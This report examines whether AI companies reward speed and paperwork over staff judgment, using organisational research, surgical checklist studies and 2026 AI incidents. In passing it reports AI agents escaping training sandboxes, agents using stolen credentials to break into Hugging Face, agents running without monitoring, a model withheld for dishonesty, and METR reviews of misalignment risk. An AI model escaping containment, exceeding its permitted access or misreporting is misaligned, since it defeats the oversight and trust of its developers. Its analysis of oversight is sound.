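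Two dozen sources are enough to show that the worry is real, but not how widespread it is in companies with thousands of staff. Readers also can't judge how much any of the sources knew about release decisions. The sources mostly feared a future choice, so their accounts are weaker evidence than they sound that executives had already put profit first.

People in charge voiced some of the same worries. Anthropic's head of alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend, wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". He was quoting an essay about slowing down by Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Repeating the chief executive's warning does not carry the risk that Sam and Dave described. However, a chief executive could want the whole industry to slow down while the company goes on rewarding launches.

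Companies' own incident reports provide firmer evidence about events but less about motives. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) escaped the sandbox, the closed environment in which the company was training it. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Yet staff did not stop the training until two and a half hours after the alarm, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Someone may have been reluctant to interrupt an expensive run, but it is just as possible that nobody was sure who could stop it, or that the reviewers needed the time to understand what they were seeing.

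### The case for releasing early

A serious argument for iterative deployment is that users find problems that testing would probably miss. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations. Testers who hold 2,000 conversations have about a 2% chance of seeing it, and doubling their time raises the chance only to about 4%. A small release that leads to a million conversations should produce about ten cases, and the company can then withdraw the model while it fixes the fault.

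Testers can find common faults before release. If a chatbot flatters people in one conversation out of 20, testers have a better than 99% chance of seeing it at least once in 100 conversations. An experienced tester who has a doubt after an afternoon has probably seen a common fault, since a rare one would seldom turn up so quickly. The best argument for releasing early, that some faults are too rare for testers to find, therefore hardly applies to doubts like those OpenAI's testers had about GPT-4o. Users revealed the flattery within days, but staff could have found it before release by giving the model a hundred bad business plans.

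Learning from users also requires that the harm appears quickly, that someone connects it to the model and that the company can undo it. An absurd compliment from a chatbot meets all three conditions. Growing dependence on a chatbot may take months to appear, and the people affected may never report it. Robinson's objection concerns the last condition, because withdrawing a model doesn't reverse a catastrophe. Some harm also happens before any release. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

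Research on ordinary software gives more support to speed. DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software teams about how often and how quickly they release changes, how many of those changes fail and how fast the teams recover. For years it has found that speed and stability tend to go together. Small changes are a large part of the reason, because a team can find the cause of a failure more easily when it has released one change than when it has released fifty at once.

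By that standard, the GPT-4o update was not an example of good fast delivery, because OpenAI released several changes at once. Releasing them one at a time might have been both faster and safer.

AI tools may be weakening the link between speed and stability. DORA's 2024 report associated a 25% increase in AI use with a drop of about 7% in stability and slightly slower delivery. In the 2025 report, teams that used more AI delivered faster, but their releases were still less stable. One likely reason is that AI makes it easy to write large changes, which are harder to check. These are survey correlations, so other differences between the teams may partly explain them.

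DORA also defines failure narrowly, as a change that breaks a service badly enough that staff have to repair it. The release of a chatbot that gently encourages struggling customers to borrow more would count as stable until somebody complained.

### Delays and pauses in 2026

AI companies did not always put speed first. In the summer, for example, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). The table lists this and other cases in which OpenAI or Anthropic held something back.

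| 2026 | Company | What it held back | What came before | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Concern about the model's hacking ability | Parekh |
| July–August | OpenAI | Some training of its newest models | The Hugging Face break-in | 刘 |
| Summer | Anthropic | Non-essential training | Three escapes from test environments | 北京商报 |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its newest models | The escape on 20 September | 北京商报 |
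| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on honesty and asking permission | Zeff |

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, and told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also shifted resources towards safety. Moving engineers out of product work changes what a company rewards, at least for those engineers.

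In each case in the table, the company was responding to an escape, a break-in, a failed test or a dangerous ability that it could demonstrate, rather than only to a tester's unease. The pauses are good evidence that these companies will slow down once they can point to a severe risk. They are much weaker evidence about how companies respond to a soft flag, because a company could stop training after every escape and still release a chatbot that its most experienced tester finds slightly off.

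The training pause also did not stop OpenAI from releasing models. Sam Altman said in August that the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Three GPT-6 models came out in September. Zeff called the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

The pauses were expensive, however. 刘 reports OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. After the September escape, the company decided to start a new training run rather than resume the interrupted one. The summer pause also became public just as some investors were complaining about growth. OpenAI's revenue had risen 18% in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, but Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion. Slowing down under that pressure suggests that OpenAI did not reward speed alone.

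Some online commenters suspected that the summer pause was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that was going badly. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether they were right. The suspicion fits GPT-6.1 Astra less well, because that model was more capable than its predecessors, and admitting that it was also less honest would be poor marketing.

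## When following the process replaces judging the case

The critique's first premise also says that AI organisations reward documented compliance more than contextual judgment. This is less obviously harmful than rewarding speed. A tester who runs out of time can't look again, but filling in a form takes an hour and may remind her of a customer she had forgotten. Whether the form helps depends on what the company does with her answers.

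### Why organisations keep rules that change little

The bank in an earlier example lets any tester halt a launch but never moves a launch date. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained how well-meaning organisations end up like this. Regulators, customers and investors expect certain structures, such as an ethics committee or a safety policy, and an organisation without them looks irresponsible. But following every rule to the letter would slow the work, so the organisation keeps the structure and lets the work carry on much as before, which is called decoupling. The committee's activity then has "ritual significance: it maintains appearances and validates an organization", in a passage that Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) quote in *Minimum Viable Ethics*. Nobody has to lie, because staff in a company with many separate departments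 and poor records of results may believe that the policy works.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), distinguished a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends. If the bank's reviewer signs the tone form without reading the chatbot's answers, the gap is between policy and practice. If she checks every answer for rude words, as the form requires, she may find none even though customers in arrears still get breezy replies. She has then followed the policy without achieving its purpose. Stricter enforcement would make her read the answers, but it wouldn't improve the replies to customers in arrears. Bromley and Powell thought the second gap was becoming more common because outsiders were getting better at checking whether organisations kept their own rules.

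Michael Power, an accounting professor, described a similar problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can rarely inspect the work itself, because there is too much of it and they lack the expertise, so they inspect the procedures, records and signatures that the organisation uses to control it. Organisations respond by producing more of what auditors can inspect. In some, a separate office handles the audit and everyone else ignores it. In others, the audit changes the work, which Power calls "colonization". For example, a tester might start choosing faults that are easy to write up over faults that worry her. The yearly outside review that Anthropic commissions focuses on procedural compliance, so it is the kind of audit Power described.

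These are theories about organisations in general. They show how compliance could displace judgment, and an AI company might still avoid it.

### How a review can be complete and change nothing

Suppose the bank reviews the tone of every new chatbot feature. Over several years it launches 100 features, each with one fault that would upset customers in distress. The review form covers rude language and wrong figures, which make up only half of the faults. The reviewer notices most of those, but she starts a week before launch, and half of the faults she finds would take more than a week to fix. She can only advise, and the product manager accepts half of the fixes there is still time to make.

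| Stage | Faults left, of 100 |
|---|---|
| The form covers the fault | 50 |
| The reviewer notices it | 40 |
| Staff still have time to repair it | 20 |
| The product manager agrees to the repair | 10 |

The bank's records show 100 completed reviews, but 90 of the 100 faults reach customers. If the bank also rates the reviewer by how many forms she completes, she may read less carefully and notice 20 faults instead of 40. Only 5 faults would then lead to a repair, and the records would still show 100 completed reviews.

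In an invented example where reviews lead to 10 repairs, training the reviewer to notice everything the form covers would raise that number only to 12 or 13. Starting early enough to repair whatever she finds would raise it to 20, and so would letting her insist on repairs. Making both changes would raise it to 40. If real reviews work similarly, a company with a disappointing review process should check whether reviews start early enough and whether reviewers can insist on repairs before it blames the reviewers.

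### What ethics staff at technology companies describe

Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Much of what they heard matches the bank's problems. One company brought in an applied scientist to help with a major launch and told them, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The team had three months until the product shipped. The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, so the problem wasn't a lack of process.

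Another interviewee's team had built a fairness measure into the company's A/B testing system, where engineers would see it beside the business figures. "Getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another," the interviewee said. Ethics staff generally had far more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Unlike measuring a problem, fixing it often interferes with a launch, so a company can collect many accurate measurements without changing many products.

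The staff also learned that product teams listened when something might break the law or make the product worse, but rarely made other concerns a priority. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the most basic version of a product that a company can release. A concern about the bank's breezy chatbot would probably not become a priority, since the chatbot's answers are lawful and correct and most customers may like them.

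Other interviews support a more favourable view of reviews. In companies with established procedures, product teams had to submit risk assessments, test results and benchmark comparisons before a launch. Several interviewees said that senior leaders read these closely. Leaders used contextual judgment when they pointed out data that a team might have cherry-picked and asked how it had chosen its criteria. Reviewers could also insist on essential changes before release, though they postponed fixes that would take longer.

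Not everyone without authority wanted it. The scientist who was told the findings didn't matter was frustrated by the compromises, but still thought product managers should make the final decision because they also had to consider cost and what the model did for users. Even when a review doesn't change the decision, it may have given the manager good information that other considerations outweighed.

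The interviews also cast doubt on the premise that AI companies reward compliance over judgment. Ahlawat and colleagues found that records of what a model does, what data it uses and who is responsible for it were typically poor or missing. In some cases the original developers had left and nobody fully understood the model. A company like that can hardly be rewarding documentation more than judgment, since it rewards neither. The premise fits companies with mature review procedures much better than those still setting them up.

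Deng and colleagues found that some companies count documentation towards performance targets. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that staff will then document more, and will exercise less judgment if the two compete for their time. But good records can also make judgment easier. Suppose a tester knows that a hospital wants to use a model for patients, and learns from the model's file that its developers trained it on questions from shoppers. The file gives her a reason to doubt that the model is suitable for patients. A documentation target is more likely to help if someone who needs the file rates it than if a system only records that it exists.

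Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed only people who did ethics work, not the product managers who rejected their advice. A manager might have remembered some of that advice as vague or impractical. The interviews also predate most of the review procedures that companies now use for their most powerful models.

### What ethics toolkits leave out

Staff who want help with a review can use a toolkit, which may be software, a checklist, a set of cards or a discussion guide. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) analysed 27 toolkits, 16 of them from technology companies, to find out what kind of work the designers thought ethics was.

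Most of the toolkits' designers pictured individual engineers or data scientists doing technical work. Typical software measures whether a model makes more mistakes for one group of people than for another. Many toolkits also advised readers to consult the people a system would affect, but few explained how to find them or what to do if they objected. According to one tool's documentation, the tool "will evaluate the current model as fair" if the model passes every fairness measure. Another tool's designers were more careful and warned that their measures don't capture all of fairness.

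A measure that suits one product can mislead in another. According to earlier research that Ahlawat and colleagues cite, engineers sometimes adapt their systems to fit the measures in a toolkit, even when those measures don't apply. They then follow the process correctly but learn little about the product. This is an example of the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell describe.

One toolkit, a set of cards from the design company IDEO, comes close to recognising a soft flag. According to the cards, anyone on a team should feel able to "trust their instincts and raise this Pause flag" when a feature doesn't feel human-centred. They don't need a measurement or proof. But Wong and colleagues point out that toolkits offer almost no help with the workplace politics that follow. A tester who raises the flag still has to face a manager with a launch date and colleagues who think she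 is being difficult. Only one of the 27 toolkits included resources to help workers organise and gain enough power to change decisions.

Wong and colleagues studied what the toolkits contained, not how teams used them. A company could combine IDEO's cards with a rule that every flag delays work by a day. The researchers also collected the toolkits in 2021 and left out many that few people seemed to use. Their study shows that the standard toolkits give a worried tester little support, but her employer may provide it in other ways.

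### The idea of ethics suppression

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) uses the term "ethics suppression" for cases where ethical oversight formally exists but has little effect on decisions. He distinguishes it from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly to impress outsiders. A company could sincerely want its reviewers to influence decisions and still suppress that influence.

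Frimpong proposes five mechanisms. Reviewers may have no power to change a decision. Short development cycles may leave them too little time, so they check procedures rather than substance. Managers may put speed and technical progress first. A company may spread responsibility over so many departments that nobody can settle a dispute. It may also promote its principles in public but give them little authority internally. These mechanisms overlap with the stages in the bank's review and are useful to check for in any company.

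The evidence that these mechanisms operate is weaker. Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using only public documents, such as company policies and news reports, and coded them all himself. He acknowledges both limits. A larger problem is that he chose companies that already had documented disputes about AI ethics, so he was almost bound to find tension between oversight and speed. To show that competition weakens oversight, he would also need to study companies under less pressure, or the same company before and after a rival's launch.

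Microsoft is an example of how hard the idea is to test. Frimpong found less visible conflict there than at Google or OpenAI, and a more developed review system. He concluded that even mature systems are exposed to ethics suppression. But little visible conflict would also be expected if Microsoft's reviews worked well. An outsider with only public documents can't tell whether a company is resolving doubts or never hearing them.

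### An outside reader of Anthropic's risk reports

An outsider who can read internal documents is in a better position. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its case on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a series of numbered claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and another is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The report also has sections on its limitations and on the company's internal review, so someone checking only for completeness would have found little to object to.

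In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the testing nonprofit METR examined whether Anthropic's argument supported its conclusion that the risk was low. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because Anthropic's models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

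Safeguards that keep a model safe may also keep a more capable successor safe, but if a model is safe because it is weak, that reassurance won't last as models improve. An auditor who recorded only that the company had assessed the risk and found it low would have missed this difference.

METR (2026) had already reviewed another part of an earlier Anthropic report, from February, on whether models could take over research and development. Anthropic had based its conclusion partly on a survey of its own staff. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and too coarse a choice of answers, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of what people had learned about the model, Claude Opus 4.6, since its release. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report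 in response.

The review probably improved the document, but it came too late to influence the release. It could still affect later models if Anthropic runs a better survey next time. The October review also concerned models that Anthropic had by the summer. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but did neither, though METR made small changes in response to the company's comments. The reviewers had only the risk report to work from and called their review relatively lightweight.

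Even with more access, METR still had to interpret the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive private data that Anthropic shared. METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgment of it.

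Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a danger in talking about audits before anyone knows what to measure. Researchers have no settled way to tell whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a good score on a safety benchmark may mean only that the model learned to do well on that benchmark. A company could therefore pass every check without anyone learning whether its models are safe. But Cotra's main worry also counts against the critique of process. If the case for safety rests on opaque judgment, even that of an experienced person, nobody can turn it into a standard or show that it is wrong, whereas other people can at least dispute written evidence.

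A regular report can also reveal facts that would otherwise stay inside the company. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses several incidents from the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on his blog, thezvi. In one, AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic's critics could hardly have asked about this if the company had not written it down.

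### Judging people on their reasoning or their results

METR's reviewers held Anthropic to account for its reasoning. A company could do the same with its own staff, which psychologists call *process accountability*, or it could judge them by how their decisions turn out, which is called *outcome accountability*. The bank uses process accountability if it asks a manager to explain why she launched the chatbot, and outcome accountability if it judges her by how many customers complain.

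In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on how people think when they expect to justify themselves. People were most careful and self-critical when they knew in advance that they would have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know. People who had already committed to a position tended to look for arguments to defend it. A manager who fills in a risk assessment before deciding on a launch may therefore find a problem, while one who fills in the same form after announcing the date will more likely produce a justification.

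Process accountability improves only some kinds of judgment. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga report three studies in which people made predictions from several cues. When each cue contributed separately to the answer, people who had to justify their process did better than people judged on results. They had no advantage when the meaning of one cue depended on another.

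Contextual judgment often involves cues that matter only in combination. In the earlier pneumonia example, neither the unfamiliar images nor the new portable scanner was alarming alone. Suppose a checklist gives each one point and requires further review at five points. The radiographer would score two and move on, although she has found the most important fact about the case. A form that only adds up separate answers would record her knowledge poorly. She would need space to explain how the answers affect one another.

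Tetlock later helped to test both kinds of accountability over a much longer period. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a ten-month tournament in which more than 1,000 people forecast world events. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer for their accuracy (outcome accountability), their reasoning (process accountability), both or neither. Forecasters with any kind of accountability beat those with none. Those who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for reasoning, and their lead grew over time. But those who answered for reasoning wrote explanations more useful to others. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than those under process accountability alone, and shared knowledge better than those under outcome accountability alone.

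This is a reason not to rely on compliance where a company can learn how its decisions turned out. But forecasters made many predictions and soon found out whether they were right, whereas people who approve AI releases, like testers, have few cases and little feedback. Judging them by results would often mean rewarding luck, so holding them accountable for their reasoning is a sensible second best. The experiments suggest asking for an explanation before the decision and having a knowledgeable person read it. Ticking a box doesn't achieve this, because it gives the reader no reasoning to assess.

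### What required steps can protect

A required step can also help the people the critique says companies ignore. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a fairness checklist in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. The practitioners thought a checklist could turn scattered personal efforts into a normal part of the job and strengthen the position of individuals who speak up for fairness.

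A checklist can help the bank's tester exercise judgment. If she tells the product manager that the chatbot sounds breezy, she is asking him to delay a launch because of her opinion. If the launch checklist includes trying the chatbot with customers in arrears, she can say that nobody has done it, and the manager has to explain why he wants to skip a step that the bank requires. She doesn't have to prove that the chatbot will do harm, and a junior employee can ask about a missing step without seeming to challenge her boss's judgment. The checklist can't help her in this way with a fault that nobody thought to put on it.

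Madaio and colleagues recorded practitioners' hopes and fears but did not measure whether launches changed. They also warned that people may misuse a checklist that doesn't fit their needs. The practitioners' hope is plausible, but a company that announces launch dates before starting the checklist would not fulfil it.

Required steps also limit favouritism. Before their companies had formal reviews, the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed mostly worked with product managers who happened to care about ethics and had the time. The least interested managers could avoid the process, even though their products may have needed the most attention. At one company, the review was optional at first, and staff went "banging on virtual doors" to persuade teams to take part. Once leaders made it compulsory, a team could no longer escape it by being busy or well connected. A system that relied entirely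 on good judgment would lose this protection, because someone would have to decide which products deserved a closer look.

### Surgical checklists in eight cities and in Ontario

The best-known evidence that a checklist can save lives comes from surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a 19-item list at hospitals in eight cities, including London, Toronto and Manila. The surgical team paused before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient had received antibiotics. Team members also introduced themselves and said what worried them about the operation.

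The researchers compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 after it. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%. Many health systems adopted the list because a single page had such a large effect.

Ontario then made its hospitals report publicly how often they used a checklist, and the hospitals soon reported almost complete compliance. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, in three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted its checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, and complications hardly changed. The checklists may still have reduced the odds of death by up to about 20%, but the results rule out anything like the halving that Haynes and colleagues saw.

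The original study may account for part of the difference. It had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements could have contributed to the fall in deaths. Its hospitals also started with about twice Ontario's death rate, which left more room for improvement, and some were much poorer than Ontario's.

How staff used the list probably mattered too. In the eight cities, local teams introduced it with training and feedback, and researchers checked what happened in the operating room. The share of patients who received all six safety measures the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%. Ontario's hospitals reported whether staff had completed the checklist. In *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), the surgeon and patient-safety pioneer Lucian Leape argued that the checklist probably failed there because many teams hadn't really used it. A nurse can mark an item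 as done while the surgeon is washing, without anyone stopping to listen.

Later results from South Carolina support this explanation. Fourteen hospitals completed a long voluntary programme for introducing the checklist, in which staff adapted it and practised using it together. Their death rate after surgery fell from 3.4% to 2.8% over three years, while the rate at the state's other hospitals rose from 3.5% to 3.7%. Hospitals that finish a demanding voluntary programme may be better run in other ways, so the checklist may not account for the whole difference.

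An AI company that reports a completed safety checklist for every release is measuring compliance, as Ontario's hospitals did. It would learn more by counting how often the checklist led someone to find a fault, repair a model or change a release date. A low count could still mean that the models were good, so the company would also have to plant a few known faults and see whether its reviewers stopped them.

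## Why staff voice or withhold doubts

During the surgical checklist, team members are supposed to voice their worries about the operation, but a nurse with a doubt can still keep quiet. The critique's third premise is that rewards for speed and compliance make people keep quiet more often, or make managers less willing to listen when they speak. The relevant research comes mostly from ordinary workplaces, with a few small studies of people who build AI products.

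### What people keep from their managers

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or complain in the hope of improving it (voice). Loyalty makes them more likely to stay and complain first. A manager has more reason to listen to someone who could easily leave. But when leaving is easy, those who care most about quality may go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Experienced AI researchers can usually find another job quickly, so both effects probably matter at AI companies.

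Many employees neither leave nor complain. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) used the title phrase to mean the widespread withholding of information about problems. They treated it as a collective condition, in which employees come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous and won't change anything. A new employee can learn this belief from colleagues without ever testing it on a manager.

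Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were taking part-time business degrees. Thirty-four (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. They most often withheld concerns about a colleague's or supervisor's competence or performance. Their most common reasons were fear that others would see them in a bad light and fear of damaging a relationship. The belief that speaking would make no difference came third, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence* (2015).

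"At least once" is a low threshold, and about half of the interviewees said they generally felt comfortable speaking up, so silence seems to be common but selective. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* describes a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* summarises a laboratory experiment and two surveys in which Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that feeling powerless makes silence more likely.

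In the 1990s Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School compared hospital units and found that the better-run ones had more drug errors on record. She had expected fewer, and concluded that their staff were more willing to report them. In a later study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, she measured *psychological safety*, a shared belief that the team is a safe place to take risks such as admitting an error or questioning a plan. Teams with more of it discussed their mistakes and asked for help more often, and also performed better. A manager who counts complaints can therefore misread them, because a team that reports many doubts may have a better product than one that reports none.

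### A rule for when people speak

In a simple model, a person voices a doubt when the chance of changing the decision, multiplied by the value she places on changing it, exceeds the personal downside of speaking. That downside can be a lost promotion, an awkward meeting or a reputation for being difficult.

Suppose the bank's tester would value a fix to the chatbot's breezy answers at 100 points.

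| Her situation | Chance of changing the decision | Expected benefit | Personal cost | Does she speak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open manager, little risk | 20% | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| Futility | 4% | 4 | 10 | No |
| Fear | 20% | 20 | 30 | No |

A colleague would see the same silence in the last two cases, but they need different remedies. If the bank credibly promises protection that halves the expected harm to each tester, the frightened tester speaks, because the expected benefit of speaking (20) now exceeds the harm (15). The tester who expects to be ignored still says nothing, because her expected benefit (4) is below the harm (5), so she needs a manager who sometimes changes his mind.

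A company that rewards speed can produce both kinds of silence. Staff have less chance of changing a decision if managers never move a launch date, and they risk more by speaking up if whoever asks for a delay has to answer for the missed date. Ali and colleagues' interviewees described the second problem, saying that time spent on a concern could keep someone from being promoted.

In the rule, value means how much the fix matters to the tester. A fault that would cost the bank millions may matter little to her, or she may care about the customers far more than the bank does. The rule leaves out conscience. Some people speak up even when they are almost sure they will lose, because they could not live comfortably with having said nothing.

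### Why a hesitation is harder to voice than a proven fault

Suppose the tester finds that the chatbot quotes the wrong interest rate. Anyone can repeat her question and see the error, so she has perhaps an even chance of moving the launch, and she loses only 5 points by reporting the error. Her expected benefit is 50, so she speaks up.

She has even less reason to voice her hesitation about tone. In the earlier example, about 31% of flagged updates had a real defect, so the 100 points are worth only 31 to her in advance. If the manager would delay for a feeling one time in ten, her expected benefit is about 3. Speaking up is also riskier for her, because she will probably turn out to be wrong and her colleagues may remember it. So she keeps quiet, although the bank would want to hear from her whenever the harm could exceed about 3.25 times the cost of waiting. The drawbacks of speaking fall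 on her, while the customers and the bank get most of the benefit.

A doubt about tone is also socially harder to raise than a factual error. Once she has shown people the wrong interest rate, the error no longer depends on her word, whereas a doubt about tone still rests on her judgment, and the argument can easily turn to whether she is oversensitive. The doubt can also sound like criticism of the colleague who wrote the chatbot's instructions, and Milliken and colleagues' interviewees avoided raising colleagues' performance more often than any other subject. James Detert and Edmondson, in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), found that many employees assume they need solid data or a solution before they speak up. Someone who assumes this would keep a hesitation to herself until she had one or the other, and by then the product may have launched.

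Some of this silence may be useful. If speaking up is difficult or risky, people will drop their weakest doubts and managers will hear fewer false alarms. But it will also deter people who lack confidence or status. Kahneman and Klein found confidence to be a poor guide to accuracy, and a senior engineer who risks little by being wrong may report a weak doubt while a new tester withholds a well-founded one.

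### What AI teams treat as out of scope

Researchers rarely get to watch AI teams discuss such doubts, because companies regard the discussions as sensitive. For *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) instead asked existing teams to play a card game about what could go wrong with imaginary AI products, then interviewed the players about how the game differed from discussions at work. The 16 players came from two teams at an American technology company, one at a European media streaming company and a group of activists. The researchers wanted to know what gives people a "license to critique", the sense that they may raise a criticism.

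At the companies, how a team handled a concern depended largely on whether it considered the concern in scope. Calling a concern out of scope lets a team avoid answering it without denying that it is true. One player at the streaming company described a colleague who raised the climate impact of large language models with people who had already been told to use them. Players also said that discussions moved quickly towards technical fixes, and that harms nobody could measure were harder to deal with.

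Some limits of this kind are reasonable. A team with a week to review a chatbot can't settle the climate question, and many of the excluded topics were moral or political objections to AI in general. But the same habit can shut out contextual judgment. One player said some engineers would answer a concern with "that's an edge case, that's never going to happen". The bank's customers in arrears are an edge case in that sense because they are a small share of the chatbot's users, but they are also the people it could hurt most.

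Even a member of a team whose job was to evaluate products for ethical problems thought she needed a "significant enough concern" before starting a conversation. Another player, whose colleagues had told her she was too negative, saved her disagreements for the issues she felt most strongly about. That is a sensible way to use limited goodwill, but it means her team doesn't hear her milder doubts.

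Status also affected whether people spoke up. A woman without an engineering background said that when an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong, she wondered whether she was the one who was wrong. A very senior colleague on the same team joked that he would talk about anything, though he might have been more careful when he was younger. Several players were more guarded around managers, but two people who played with their own manager said they could speak freely. They all worked in a formal ethics team whose job was to raise problems.

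Widder and colleagues studied too few people to say how common any of this is, and they warn against applying their results elsewhere without more research. They also doubt that a game can change a product directly, since the players return to the same managers and deadlines. A game may help people find colleagues who share their concerns, which is useful if each thought they were alone.

### How a group of doubters can look unanimous

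Psychologists call it *pluralistic ignorance* when most members of a group privately doubt something but each believes the others don't. A product presentation can easily create it. One of Widder and colleagues' players described large company meetings where thumbs-up symbols and praise filled the chat while someone presented a technology she had concerns about. Others in the audience may have had concerns too, but she could see only the praise.

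Suppose five testers all have doubts about the bank's chatbot. Two of them would speak if one other person had already spoken. The third would need to hear two people first, the fourth three and the fifth four. Nobody starts, so the meeting is silent. If one of the first two becomes willing to go first, the other joins in, followed by the third, fourth and fifth. One person's willingness to speak first has changed the outcome, although nobody's opinion of the chatbot has changed.

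Silence in a meeting can badly mislead a manager. With the rates from the earlier soft-flag example, if five testers judged independently and honestly reported no doubts, the chance of a defect would fall from 10% to about 0.3%. But if all five would have kept quiet whatever they thought, their silence is not evidence either way, and the chance is still 10%.

Research outside AI suggests that this happens among powerful people too. For *Pluralistic Ignorance in Corporate Boards* (2005), James Westphal and Michael Bednar surveyed outside directors of American companies. They found that when a company was doing badly, directors tended to underestimate how many of the others shared their concerns about its strategy, which made them less likely to voice those concerns. A single ally can make people much more willing to dissent. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people often agreed with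 a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, but they did so only about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer.

People may also stay quiet because they assume someone else has checked. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Generative AI Use by Product Managers*, interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, most of them at technology companies. One, called Peter in the paper, said he trusted his colleagues to have made sure a product was responsible because so many teams had to approve it, though he added that this might be a cop-out. If every team reasons this way, a product can be approved without anyone having looked for problems. Another manager thought leaders could prevent this by setting a careful tone, which "frees everyone else in the organization to say the thing they're worried about".

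### How much AI practitioners fear speaking up

Smith and colleagues also surveyed 300 people in product management and related jobs. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that concern about being labelled a "troublemaker" made it hard to use AI responsibly. The average was 2.59, slightly on the side of disagreement, although some respondents clearly did report this concern.

Those who worried more about the label were also much less comfortable raising issues (a correlation of 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect match), though some overlap is unsurprising because the two questions are so similar. Worried respondents also had slightly more suggestions for their supervisors about using AI responsibly. That correlation was only 0.12 and barely reached statistical significance, but it doesn't support the idea that anxious people are quiet because they have nothing to say.

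In the survey, only 19% of respondents said their organisation had clear incentives for responsible use of AI. People who named a lack of incentives as a problem scored 3.13 for discomfort about raising issues, against 2.79 for everyone else. The difference is modest, and it could arise because unhappy employees report more problems of all kinds. The respondents also worked in many industries, including manufacturing and retail, and fewer than half were product managers. Many used AI tools at work but had no say over the release of a model.

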